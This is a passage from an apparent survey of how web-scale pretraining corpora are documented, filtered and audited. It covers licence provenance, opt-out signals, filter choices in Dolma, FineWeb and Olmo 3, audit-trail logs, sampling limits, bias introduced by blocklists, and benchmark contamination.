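The annotators cut the share without a licence to about 30 percent, so in most cases the information existed but was missing from the sites. The last column can mislead because it includes datasets whose restrictive licence was missing from the site, so the full counts give a clearer picture of the danger. Hugging Face labelled 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, but the audit confirmed this for only 176. It found no licence for 164 and put the remaining 122 under non-commercial or academic terms. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistook the licence of the code for that of the data.

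Some of the 122 are debatable. The audit counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Mahari and colleagues acknowledge that these terms may not bind someone who only downloads a dataset that another person generated.

People also lost track of the original sources as they packed datasets into larger collections. Volunteers read about 500 papers to recover them, but for 7 percent of the datasets they could identify the source only as an undisclosed part of the web. This work is feasible for 1,858 datasets but not for tens of millions of websites. Kandpal and colleagues, who built the Common Pile, warn of a related problem, licence laundering, where someone redistributes a work under a licence they had no right to give. If the farming portal put an open licence on Halima's article, software would find what looks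 like a valid licence, even though the portal had no right to grant it.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether works labelled with a common permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, include the licence text and copyright notice. These licences let people do almost anything with a work if they pass on both. The audit covered chains made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model, where all three had a permissive licence label. Of the 1,015 datasets, 3.5 percent included the full licence text and 2.3 percent included both the text and the notice, compared with 74.2 percent of the applications.

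When a dataset did have both, only 28 percent of the models trained on it preserved the notice, though this figure is based on only about 23 datasets. A missing file doesn't mean that the creator objects to reuse, but a developer who needs to prove permission would usually have only a one-word label as evidence.

### Text written by models

One way model-written text gets into a corpus is through crawlers, which collect it from websites with nothing to mark it as model-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) had to analyse the text itself to estimate how much of Common Crawl came from models. It could attempt this for only 58 percent of 194.9 billion page captures, because the rest were too short or impossible to parse.

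Dataset builders also use models to generate text on purpose, by having them rewrite web pages or invent exercises. Builders could keep a complete record of this text, since they know the model, the instructions and any page they started from. Without that record, a rewritten page is harder to trace than a copied one. If a writer asks a builder to delete her article, a search by address or wording will miss the questions and answers that a model made from it.

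Hohensinner and colleagues point out that training on text rewritten by a model adds a second layer of unknown sources. The new model learns from another model's output, and that earlier model's training data may be secret. The earlier model can pass on biases or proprietary material that its developer included by accident. Even a complete record of the rewriting step would not show what the earlier model was trained on.

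The terms for using model-generated text are equally uncertain. In the 2023 audit, models had generated 45 percent of the datasets with non-commercial or academic terms, compared with less than 14 percent of the others. Much of that text came from OpenAI's models. A builder who wants to use it needs to know which company's terms applied when it was generated, so there are also legal reasons to record the model's name and the date.

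### Remedies and what they can do at web scale

The simplest remedy is to store a few source fields with every document: its web address, the crawl date, any licence that software found and its position on the page, and the addresses of copies that deduplication removed. For model-written text, the fields would name the model and the source document. Software can fill in all of these fields during processing. At a generous 200 bytes per document, the fields for the 9.7 billion web documents behind Olmo 3 would take up about 2 terabytes, while the text itself takes up more than 30. Builders still drop such fields, and Kandpal and colleagues note that Common Corpus, another large open collection, does not keep full licence information for each document across all its sources.

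If a dataset's source fields include each page's address and crawl date, a builder can look up the robots.txt rules the site had at the time, apply a refusal the site makes later, or delete everything from one domain. But the builder can't recover an author's name if the crawl didn't record it separately.

Industry groups want more ambitious data provenance standards, which *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes. The standards, still unfinished in 2025, would record in machine-readable form who handled the data at each step, when, and with what software. The record could also include a cryptographic hash for each step, a short code computed from the data that changes if anyone alters the data. Engineers, lawyers and purchasing departments would consult the record to judge whether they may use the data.

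Software companies already use a similar record, the bill of materials, which lists a product's components and their licences. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI. These records suit a corpus made from 30 known collections but help less with 30 million websites, because somebody still has to find out the terms for each one. Jewitt and colleagues similarly criticise existing compliance tools for assuming that licence information exists and is reliable. A hash can show that Halima's article hasn't changed since the portal published it, but not whether the portal had the right to publish it.

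For fine-tuning data, Mahari and colleagues offer Data Provenance Cards, a kind of bibliography that software generates. When someone merges two collections, their cards can be joined, whereas two long datasheets would need rewriting. But the quality of the cards depends on the tracing behind them, which people did by hand.

Machine-readable opt-outs have made the most progress recently. The hosting company Cloudflare has added a line to the robots.txt files it manages where site owners can state separate preferences for search, AI training and other AI uses. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed a short addition to robots.txt that would let owners refuse AI training by all crawlers at once. As CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) explains, owners previously had to write separate commands for every bot. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic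 have promised to support the new signal by 2027.

In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Alissa Cooper (2026) cautions that the proposal has no official status at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet standards body, whose working group on AI preferences has two drafts that are further along. She expects that the four companies' support may make the signal a standard in practice anyway. She regrets that the signal has no matching option for search, since two of the companies control almost the entire search market, and notes that the industry's attention has moved from training to what models look up when answering questions.

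A single line for all crawlers would fix the problem of unknown and misspelt names, and it takes almost no effort at any scale. But TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out that the signal governs how companies use a page, not whether their bots may fetch it. A page that carries the signal can therefore still end up in an archive. A developer who takes the page from that archive two years later has to look up the site's preference, which is impossible if someone has removed the page's address. Unlike a ban on crawling, an opt-out from use therefore depends on source fields.

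### Why an address is not permission

Opt-outs and fields that record a page's source work for billions of pages because software can process them without knowing who wrote the text. Since they don't identify the author, neither establishes permission to use the text. A web address identifies the site that served a page on the day it was crawled, but the site's owner may not have written the text, may have copied it, or may have since sold the domain. Fetching a page successfully shows only that the server did not block the crawler.

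Recording a page's web address is still useful because objectors can search for it and dataset builders can use it to find someone to ask. It also lets builders list the domains they crawled, which some laws now require. But to claim permission, a builder needs evidence of who wrote the page, what licence applies and which parts of the page it covers. So far, only people have been able to gather that evidence reliably, one source at a time.

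For the tomato article, the corpus could record a working address, the correct crawl date and a robots.txt file that allowed the visit, and all three would come from the farming portal. Halima had offered her text to anyone who credited her, but even with every field filled in, the builder would credit the portal instead.

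## Recording how the text was filtered

Most decisions about a web corpus are choices about how to filter it. The filters in *Olmo 3* discarded about 85 percent of its web documents before deduplication.

An implementation diary for such a corpus can have an entry for every filter, but not for every discarded page. Each entry would record what the filter examines, where its threshold lies, how much text it removes, and who set the threshold and why.

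The builders of a few public corpora have published much of this. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI made for its OLMo language models. The institute also released the data and code for OLMo 2, presented in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and for Olmo 3. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments behind FineWeb, Hugging Face's corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

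The table lists the main filters for Dolma's web text.

| Filter | Unit it examines | What it removes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Page | Pages scoring below 0.5 for English | 61.7% of the data by size |
| Repeated addresses | Page | Pages with an address already in the corpus | 53.2% of documents |
| Exact copies | Page | Identical or empty pages | 14.9% of the remaining documents |
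| Gopher rules | Page | Pages with too few words, too much repetition and similar faults | 15.2% of characters |
| Punctuation | Paragraph | Paragraphs that do not end in punctuation | 22.7% of characters |
| Toxicity | Sentence | Sentences scoring above 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% of the text |
| Repeated paragraphs | Paragraph | Paragraphs already in the corpus | 18.7% of paragraphs |

Because the percentages refer to different units, nobody can multiply them to find out how much text survived.

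### Language identification

The Dolma, FineWeb and Olmo 3 teams all identified English pages with fastText, a text classifier. Dolma's threshold is 0.5, while FineWeb and Olmo 3 use 0.65. The FineWeb team took its setup from an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, and the Olmo 3 team copied the setup of another, DCLM. Neither team reports testing a different threshold.

Soldaini and colleagues checked whether their filter discriminates against regional varieties of English. They ran it on the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from nine countries. At a threshold of 0.5 it kept every document, and most would have passed even at 0.9. But local experts had chosen those texts as examples of English, so the result is less reassuring for a Jamaican forum where people switch between English and Patois.

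For Olmo 3, the language filter removed only 2.4 percent of documents, which may reflect when the filter ran rather than a much more lenient standard than Dolma's. Dolma's software checked the language first, whereas the Olmo 3 team left this slow step until other filters had removed most pages. The team points out that the order of these filters doesn't change which pages survive. However, it does change the reason given for a page's removal. A Polish newspaper might learn that its pages had failed a rule about length or symbols, although the language filter would have removed them anyway.

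### Quality rules

Rules about length removed 103.4 billion documents from the Olmo 3 pool, more than any other step. Rules about symbols and letters removed the next most (56.5 billion), followed by rules about repetition (32.1 billion). The text of *Olmo 3* does not give the length limits, so readers have to look for them in the code.

The teams' most interesting disagreement is about punctuation. The filter for C4, an older web corpus, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, which removed menus and buttons but also headings and lists. Soldaini and colleagues trained small models on differently filtered text and found that this rule alone worked better than the full set of C4 rules. It worked best when combined with the rules DeepMind had used for its model Gopher, so they kept both.

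Penedo and colleagues found that the punctuation rule improved results on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, more than any other single C4 rule, but they rejected it because it removed about 30 percent of all tokens. Using the rule, as C4 did, and rejecting it are both defensible. Since both teams published their reasons, later builders can decide which case is closer to their own.

To replace the rule, Penedo and colleagues needed milder ones. They computed more than 50 statistics for two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of which had produced a better model than the other, and looked for values that were more common in the worse version. This gave them 16 possible rules. They trained models to test each one and kept three:

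| A page goes if | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% |
| 10% or more of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.5% |
| 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.7% |

Together the three rules removed about 22 percent of tokens and raised the average test score by about 1 percent.

FineWeb's published experiments are probably the closest thing to a public implementation diary for a pretraining corpus. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 GPU hours, and they describe the failures as well as the successes. But the reason they give for a rule is nearly always that it raised scores on eight benchmarks without removing too much text. A page of short-lined poems could fail the third rule, and losing it would probably not affect scores on the benchmarks, which test knowledge and common sense.

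The experiments also used small models, with 1.7 billion parameters for FineWeb and 1.2 billion for Dolma. Soldaini and colleagues warn that some of their decisions may not be relevant for larger models.

### Classifier scores

A quality classifier learns from examples of good and bad text, not from a written definition of quality, so whoever picks the examples makes the most important decision.

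For Olmo 3, the good examples were a collection of instructions with answers, explanations from a Reddit forum, and two sets of chatbot conversations. The bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer to a question, so a well-written parish newsletter may not score well. The instructions and Reddit explanations follow DCLM. The team added the chatbot conversations but does not explain why.

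The team then sorted the pages into 24 topics, ranked them by score within each topic, and threw away the bottom 40 percent. It included some of the best pages up to seven times. Small models trained on this selection did better than models trained on only the top 50, 30, 10 or 5 percent of pages. The team says it found the limit of seven by experiment but gives no reason for choosing 40 percent.

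This cut is easy to miss because the team's table of filtering steps shows the quality classifier removing no documents. At that point the classifier only assigns scores, and the team discards documents later, when it chooses its mix. At least two thirds of the 9.67 billion web documents that remained after deduplication are absent from the final mix, partly because of their scores and partly because of the proportions the team chose for each topic.

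Soldaini and colleagues avoided quality classifiers for Dolma's web text, citing arguments from earlier dataset builders. They dislike even the term "quality filter", because such filters, including their own rules, select text by "inherently ideological" criteria. They also compared their rules with an existing score for how closely a page resembles Wikipedia. Applying the rules did not change the proportions of pages with high, medium and low scores, so the two methods seem to pick up different features of a page.

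Penedo and colleagues explain their filtering more fully for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. They had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a smaller model to predict those ratings, and kept pages that the smaller model scored at 3 or higher. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than 9 percent of FineWeb. They chose 3 because it improved results on knowledge and reasoning tests without hurting results on others, such as HellaSwag, too much. They had also told Llama 3 to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages.

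The selection raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. Penedo and colleagues also compared the topics in the two corpora and found that FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of text on education and history, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. A travel writer can therefore see that the filter reduces the share of writing like hers, which she could not learn from the threshold alone.

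### Toxicity and private information

Soldaini and colleagues trained two classifiers on comments that people had labelled as hateful, obscene or otherwise toxic. They tested thresholds of 0.4 and 0.0004. The stricter threshold, 0.0004, removed 29 to 35 percent of the text and generally produced the better model, but they chose 0.4 because the stricter one would have left too little text. The toxicity, quality and deduplication filters mostly removed different passages, so together they removed more text than expected. The researchers planned to start the next version with more crawl data and use stricter thresholds.

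A good diary entry would look much like this, with the alternatives, the evidence, the reason for choosing the worse-performing option, and a plan. But the plan is hard to follow across later releases. The web filtering steps in Olmo 3 include a blocklist of adult and spam sites but no toxicity classifier, and their description does not explain the change. When each release has its own report, a decision to drop something can go unrecorded.

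Soldaini and colleagues also ran their toxicity classifier on Reddit forums for different countries. The share of comments it marked as toxic differed by less than 5 percent between any two places, which they take as a sign of little or no bias. If they mean percentage points, the gap could still be large for a filter that removes only about 6 percent of web text. The test is also valid only if people in all these forums are equally toxic, and it can't detect bias against a dialect within one country, such as African American English.

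The Olmo 3 team took a different approach to private information in academic PDFs, asking whether each type of document was "intended for public dissemination". A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a person's name and employer, but only the paper's author meant to publish them. People worked out which types were unsuitable, and two language models applied their distinctions, removing 4.9 percent of the documents. The reason for this filter, unlike most of the reasons for the quality rules, does not depend on a benchmark, and someone with no technical training can argue with it.

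### Deduplication

Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 of their crawls, starting with the newest. This removed up to 90 percent of the text from the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens, but the resulting model was barely better than one trained without deduplication. To find out why, they trained two models on text from a 2013 crawl, one on the 31 billion tokens that had survived and the other on 171 billion tokens of the text they had removed. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The surviving pages had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

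They then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced a much better model. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing pages with only a few copies can do harm.

The Olmo 3 team deduplicated across all its crawls, even though it accepted that many copies can be a weak sign of quality. It wanted to start with as little repetition as possible and then repeat only pages with high quality scores. Both teams gave reasons for their opposite choices. When there were several exact copies, the Olmo 3 team kept an arbitrary one and said so in its report.

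### What the code leaves out

Released code is the best record of what a team did, provided it is the version the team ran. Prose is less reliable, as *Olmo 3* shows. Its main text describes extracting text from Common Crawl's full copies of web pages, but its appendix lists Common Crawl's ready-made text files as the source. The difference matters because Penedo and colleagues got a better model by training on text extracted from the full copies. For one deduplication step, the corpus is divided into 57 parts in the main text but 56 in the appendix. In the table of filtering steps, the removals add up to 216.9 billion documents, about 3 billion more than the difference between the pool's stated sizes before and after filtering.

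None of these slips suggests bad faith, and anyone with the code and data can probably resolve them. But they may not be able to tell why the programmer chose a setting, because a line that sets the English threshold to 0.65 looks the same whether they tested ten values or copied the number. When one team copies a threshold from another, which may have copied it too, the problem of many hands returns, because no team has to justify it.

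Soldaini and colleagues come closer than most to naming who was responsible for each filtering decision. Their list of contributions credits Khyathi Chandu and Aakanksha Naik with developing the toxicity filter, for example, and Luca Soldaini with the approach to language filtering. They also write that the team often made major decisions in weekly meetings, messaging apps and internal documents, which were open to everyone at the institute. The fullest record of their reasons is probably in chat messages that outsiders can't read.

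### How an overall rate hides a loss

Even a complete list of filters and removal rates may not show whose writing was removed from a corpus. In a hypothetical example, a builder has 1 million English documents, including 20,000 from Jamaican forums. Many of the forum posts are short and lack full stops, so a quality rule keeps 15 percent of the forum documents but 30 percent of the rest.

| | Before | Share kept | After |
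|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaican forums | 20,000 (2%) | 15% | 3,000 (1%) |
| Everything else | 980,000 (98%) | 30% | 294,000 (99%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 29.7% | 297,000 |

The forums' share of the corpus has halved, but the builder reports only that the rule kept 29.7 percent of documents. That figure would have been 30 percent if the rule had kept forum posts at the same rate as other documents, and 29.4 percent if it had deleted every forum post. Nobody could tell from the overall rate alone which of these cases had occurred.

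In general, if a group makes up a share *s* of the input, and the filter keeps a fraction *r* of the group's text and *q* of everything else, the group's new share is

*s*′ = *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*q*).

A second filter with the same two rates would reduce the forums' share to about 0.5 percent, and a third to about 0.25 percent. Several modestly biased filters can therefore skew the corpus more than one strongly biased filter. Soldaini and colleagues tested the language and toxicity filters separately on varieties of English, so they could not detect a combined effect.

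The remedy is to report retention by group. If each document still has its web address, software can count pages from every domain, or every country's domains, before and after each filter. This doesn't work for groups that no metadata field identifies, such as people who write in a dialect on international sites.

Outsiders who have only the finished corpus can't calculate these rates, because they don't know what went in. They could run the released filters on the original crawl. The filtering run for Olmo 3, without deduplication, cost about $11,300 in computing time, which a university could afford. RedPajama v2 makes this easier by providing 84 unfiltered crawls with labels from many common filters attached, so anyone can see which pages a given filter would remove. Soldaini and colleagues object that this leaves model developers to do the filtering themselves.

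### Audit trails

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording technical events and human decisions in one log. For pretraining, the log would cover the source and licence of each part of the corpus, the policies for filtering and deduplication, and every version of the data that enters training. Software would record most technical events as they happen.

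People would add three types of entry. An *approval* authorises something, such as the use of a dataset. A *waiver* permits an exception to a normal safeguard for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* is a statement that something is true, for instance that a licence allows the intended use. Each entry includes the person responsible, a reason, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

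Dolma's toxicity threshold would fit well as a waiver, with the shortage of text as the reason and a stricter threshold in the next version as the condition. The Olmo 3 team would then have found the unmet condition in the log and might have recorded why it chose a different approach.

To make tampering visible, the log links its entries in a chain. Each entry *e* gets a hash *h*, which software computes from the entry and the previous hash:

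*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

If someone later edits entry 40, a program that recomputes the chain will report that the stored hash no longer matches. But a company that controls the whole file could edit entry 40 and recompute every later hash, or delete the last ten entries, and the program would not detect either change. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services as stronger protection, but their demonstration uses only the chain.

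The demonstration is a small Python library for adapting and running existing models. It logs the start and end of fine-tuning, test results and requests to a running model, and it has a tool for entering approvals, waivers and attestations. For a dataset, it records the name, version, origin, number of rows and a summary of the preprocessing. Ojewale and colleagues do not try it on a pretraining pipeline. There, one summary would have to cover every filter in this section unless the team running the pipeline logged each filter separately.

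They also report no trial with developers or auditors. They call for studies of how both groups would use the logs, and for field experiments on whether having a log changes anyone's behaviour. A log records the order of events but not which one caused a harm. A long-running system can produce millions of entries, so auditors would need software to search and summarise them.

Who should have access to the log is also an open question. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to share its log could publish signed references to the entries, with a few harmless details. Outsiders could then confirm that someone had approved a filter, but they couldn't read the reason.

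## Testing a corpus too large to read

The lifecycle framework's testing report has two parts, requirements testing and adversarial testing, and both depend on someone being able to examine the data. As Hohensinner and colleagues point out, developers now want far more text than people can verify by hand, and FineWeb alone takes up 44 terabytes. Testers therefore read small random samples and use software to check the rest. The software can count documents by website or date, detect duplicates, and search for phone numbers or questions from published tests.

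The best-known corpus audits, which examine what a corpus contains, date from 2021 to 2023. The corpus builders had not written specifications with pass marks, so the auditors could report what they found but not whether the corpus had failed, which a proper testing report would state.

### A hundred lines per language

For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers who together knew about 70 languages checked 205 corpora from five public collections. Two, OSCAR and mC4, are monolingual, and the other three pair sentences with their translations. The volunteers marked about 100 random lines from each corpus as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, for pairs, wrongly translated. A native speaker needed less than two minutes to check 100 well-formed English lines, while someone working with a dictionary in an unfamiliar language could need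 two hours.

The volunteers found no correct sentences in 15 of the corpora, and fewer than half the sentences were usable in 87. Much of the Shona text in mC4 was in fact Kinyarwanda, and much of the Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. Users had missed these problems partly because of how people average results.

| Collection | Correct, averaged over languages | Correct, averaged over sentences |
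|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% |
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% |

A sentence drawn at random from all of mC4 has a 63 percent chance of being in one of eight large European languages, where the text is nearly perfect. OSCAR as a whole would pass a requirement that 95 percent of its sentences be correct, even though seven of the 51 OSCAR corpora in the audit had no correct sentences in their samples. A multilingual corpus therefore needs a separate sample and result for each language.

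The volunteers read at most 0.002 percent of the sentences in any collection and concentrated on small languages, so Kreutzer and colleagues call their error rates rough estimates. But a random sample of 100 lines is enough to show that a corpus is useless. If even 5 percent of the lines were correct, the sample would have about a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one of them. The testers don't have to be fluent, either. On a subset of CCAligned, people who did not speak the language agreed with proficient speakers 79 percent of the time about whether a line was correct.

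Fixing the corpora was harder than finding their problems. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a stronger language classifier over the worst parts of CCAligned, the median share of correct text rose from 14 to 44 percent, but the classifier also removed most of the good sentences. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) presents a new release of OSCAR meant to fix problems that Isaac Caswell, one of the auditors, and colleagues had pointed out. It also describes manual curation of a large multilingual corpus as still very expensive.

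### Why samples miss rare harms

The accuracy of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. If 95 percent of 10,000 random documents are in English, the true share is probably within half a percentage point of that, whether the corpus has 3 million documents or 10 billion. Testers can therefore use a small sample to check requirements about large shares of a corpus, such as its languages or the amount of spam.

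Rare harms are different. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of a billion contain someone's private medical records. The harmful share *p* is one in a million, and the chance that a random sample of *n* documents includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a corpus of one billion documents contains a thousand harmful ones, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including any of them. To have a 95 percent chance, the tester needs about 3/*p* documents, where *p* is the harmful share of the corpus, or three million in this case. Reading them at one minute each would take about 25 working years, and the tester could expect to find only three of the thousand. Finding nothing in a sample is also weak evidence that the corpus is clean. If a tester reads 10,000 documents and finds no harmful ones, the harmful share is probably below 3 in 10,000, but the corpus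 could still contain nearly 300,000 harmful documents.

Some problems affect only a few documents per million. *FLUX* (2026) searched about 62 million documents for text from nine benchmarks and found it in 243, or roughly four per million. Someone reading 10,000 of the documents would have had a 4 percent chance of seeing one. The software found them because it had the exact text to look for.

Often nobody has the exact text to search for, so testers use a classifier instead. A classifier might catch 900 of the 1,000 medical records and wrongly flag one in every thousand harmless documents. It would then flag about a million harmless documents, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents would be a medical record. But a person who read 10,000 flagged documents would find about nine medical records, compared with a 1 percent chance of finding any in a random sample of the same size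 from the whole corpus.

Sampling can test broad requirements, but it can't rule out rare harms. Detecting those requires targeted searches, like the ones outside researchers used to find abuse images in the image dataset LAION-5B. A targeted search can rule out only the kinds of harm the tester thought to look for.

### The audit of C4

Google researchers made C4, a corpus of 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, from a single Common Crawl snapshot. They released the scripts for making it, but running them cost thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published a copy that anyone could download, along with two less heavily filtered versions and a search index. They recommend that the documentation of a web corpus cover its metadata, the text it includes and the text its filters removed.

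For C4's metadata, "Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" counted tokens by website. The largest source was patents.google.com, and American military sites contributed 34 million tokens. To estimate when pages were written, the paper looked up a million web addresses in the Internet Archive, and 92 percent of the dates fell between 2011 and 2019. However, the archive had recorded only about 65 percent of the addresses in C4, and it sometimes records a page long after publication. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51 percent were on servers in the United States. India, which has tens of millions of English speakers, had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States. That figure probably overstates the gap, since an Indian website may rent an American server.

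Dodge and colleagues also found machine-generated text through their count by website. Google automatically translates foreign patents into English, and more than 10 percent of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in another language. Some of these offices also accept human translations, so the figure is an upper limit on the machine-translated share. Other patents are scans of old paper documents and contain spelling errors from text-recognition software. Both kinds passed all of C4's filters, although its builders had wanted natural English.

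Dodge and colleagues also found social bias in the text. In paragraphs that mention the word "Jewish", 73 percent of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 66 percent for "Arab". A model pretrained on C4 showed the same preference when it answered questions about the two groups. They say they did not prove that the text caused the model's bias.

### Whose writing the blocklist removed

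C4's builders dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with and without this filter. The filter removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. They then used software to label each document by variety of English.

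| Variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The overall rate of 8 percent hid these differences. The filter also removed many pages that were not obscene. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31 percent belonged to groups that were mostly sexual, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mention sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage.

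The dialect labels are rough because the software was trained on tweets, not web pages. The list also includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, so that word may have caused both the label and the removal. That would make the comparison less precise, but the writing would still be missing from the corpus.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against word blocklists. Soldaini and colleagues later filtered Dolma's web text with classifiers that score whole sentences, and they checked their filters on different varieties of English before release.

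### Counting and searching ten corpora

Dodge and colleagues had studied one corpus in depth. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, again including Dodge, ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. The analyses needed only two basic operations, counting and searching. A list of every ten-word sequence in a corpus would not fit in memory, so for some counts the software stores a short hash of each sequence, although two sequences will occasionally share the same hash.

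About half the documents in the RedPajama corpus were duplicates. The Pile had more than 60 percent, largely because its builders had repeated some sources on purpose. The most common duplicate in OSCAR, a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, occurred 1.8 million times.

Simple counts also revealed faults that nobody had expected. Elazar and colleagues plotted documents by length and looked for spikes. Nearly 1 percent of the documents in the Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone had cut documents in a collection of mathematics problems to that length. C4 contained no exact duplicates, but a spike revealed a phone-directory site whose pages differed only in the phone number.

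To find personal data, the team searched for patterns typical of email addresses and phone numbers. They then checked by hand 100 matches of each kind in each corpus to see how many were real.

| Corpus | Email addresses (share of matches that were real) | Phone numbers (share of matches that were real) |
|---|---|---|
| mC4, English part | 201 million (92%) | 4 billion (66%) |
| OSCAR | 62.8 million (100%) | 107 million (91%) |
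| RedPajama | 35.2 million (100%) | 70.2 million (94%) |
| The Pile | 19.8 million (43%) | 38 million (65%) |
| C4 | 7.6 million (99%) | 19.7 million (92%) |

The check measures false alarms but not misses, such as an email address that someone wrote as "name at site dot com". A pattern also can't distinguish a private mobile number from a restaurant's. Even so, the figures for the Pile are much more informative than the "Not applicable" in its datasheet.

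The Allen Institute was building Dolma at the same time, and Elazar and colleagues report that the audit exposed noisy repeated phrases and a bug in Dolma's first deduplication software. Luca Soldaini worked on both projects, which must have made it easy to pass the findings on, whereas OSCAR's critics had to wait for a new release.

### Searching for test questions

Developers evaluate models on published benchmarks, and a model trained on the questions may get a misleadingly high score. Few developers report this train-test overlap fully. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, found that none of 41 model releases met their criterion for full reporting.

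Anyone with access to a corpus can measure its overlap with a benchmark. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches to benchmark text, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. In QNLI, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a given sentence answers a given question, 53.6 percent of the sentences appeared in C4 but only 1.8 percent of the questions did. The sentences come from Wikipedia, so their presence in C4 is expected, and a model trained on one still has to determine whether it answers the question.

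Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched a much larger body of text, 46 terabytes. They used an index, borrowed from genetics, that takes up less than half as much space as the text itself. They cut each test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculated

*η* = pieces found in the corpus / all pieces.

They call an item "dirty" if *η* is at least 80 percent. For each of six benchmarks, the table gives the share of items that are dirty when checked against the Pile, the filtered web corpus DCLM-Baseline and one unfiltered crawl.

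| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-Baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| SQuAD (reading passages) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

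The Pile and DCLM-Baseline could not have contained the AIME questions, because both are older than the competition. A corpus that passes this test today may therefore fail it after its builders add a new crawl. Xu and colleagues run a public bulletin that tracks the overlap and lets anyone submit another benchmark.

They also had a language model sort the dirty items. In DCLM-Baseline, 83 percent of them appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark, 11 percent appeared without the answer, and 1 percent were false alarms. One false alarm was the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurred in an unrelated dialogue.

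Results depend heavily on the matching rule. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a corpus of model-written science text, reports confirmed overlap in 17 of 159.6 million documents. Another 190 matches had all proved false when read. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) counts any document that shares a sequence of ten words or tokens with a test item. That rule flagged 5,991 of 10.5 million documents in the worst batch of model-written text, a rate about 5,000 times that of *QVAC Genesis III*. Much of the difference may come from the rule, so an overlap rate is of little use unless the testing report also gives the rule.

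All these methods look for shared wording, so they can miss rephrased questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning instead. They took 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training, and converted each text into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A language model then judged whether the closest pairs were equivalent. Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one equivalent in the training data, as did 76 percent of the harder CodeForces problems. No standard method for removing overlap caught more than 6.5 percent of the equivalent pairs.

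Whether this counts as contamination is debatable. One of the MBPP problems is to flatten a nested list, which any programming textbook might cover. To test whether such text gives a model an unfair advantage, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data that included rephrased questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They used 4 of these questions per 10,000 items, the rate they had estimated for real data. Scores on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Such gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks in their experiments, which suggests that the models had improved at one test rather than at reasoning in general. However, the related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. Spiesberger and colleagues had also found no natural equivalents of MuSR questions in the Olmo 3 data.

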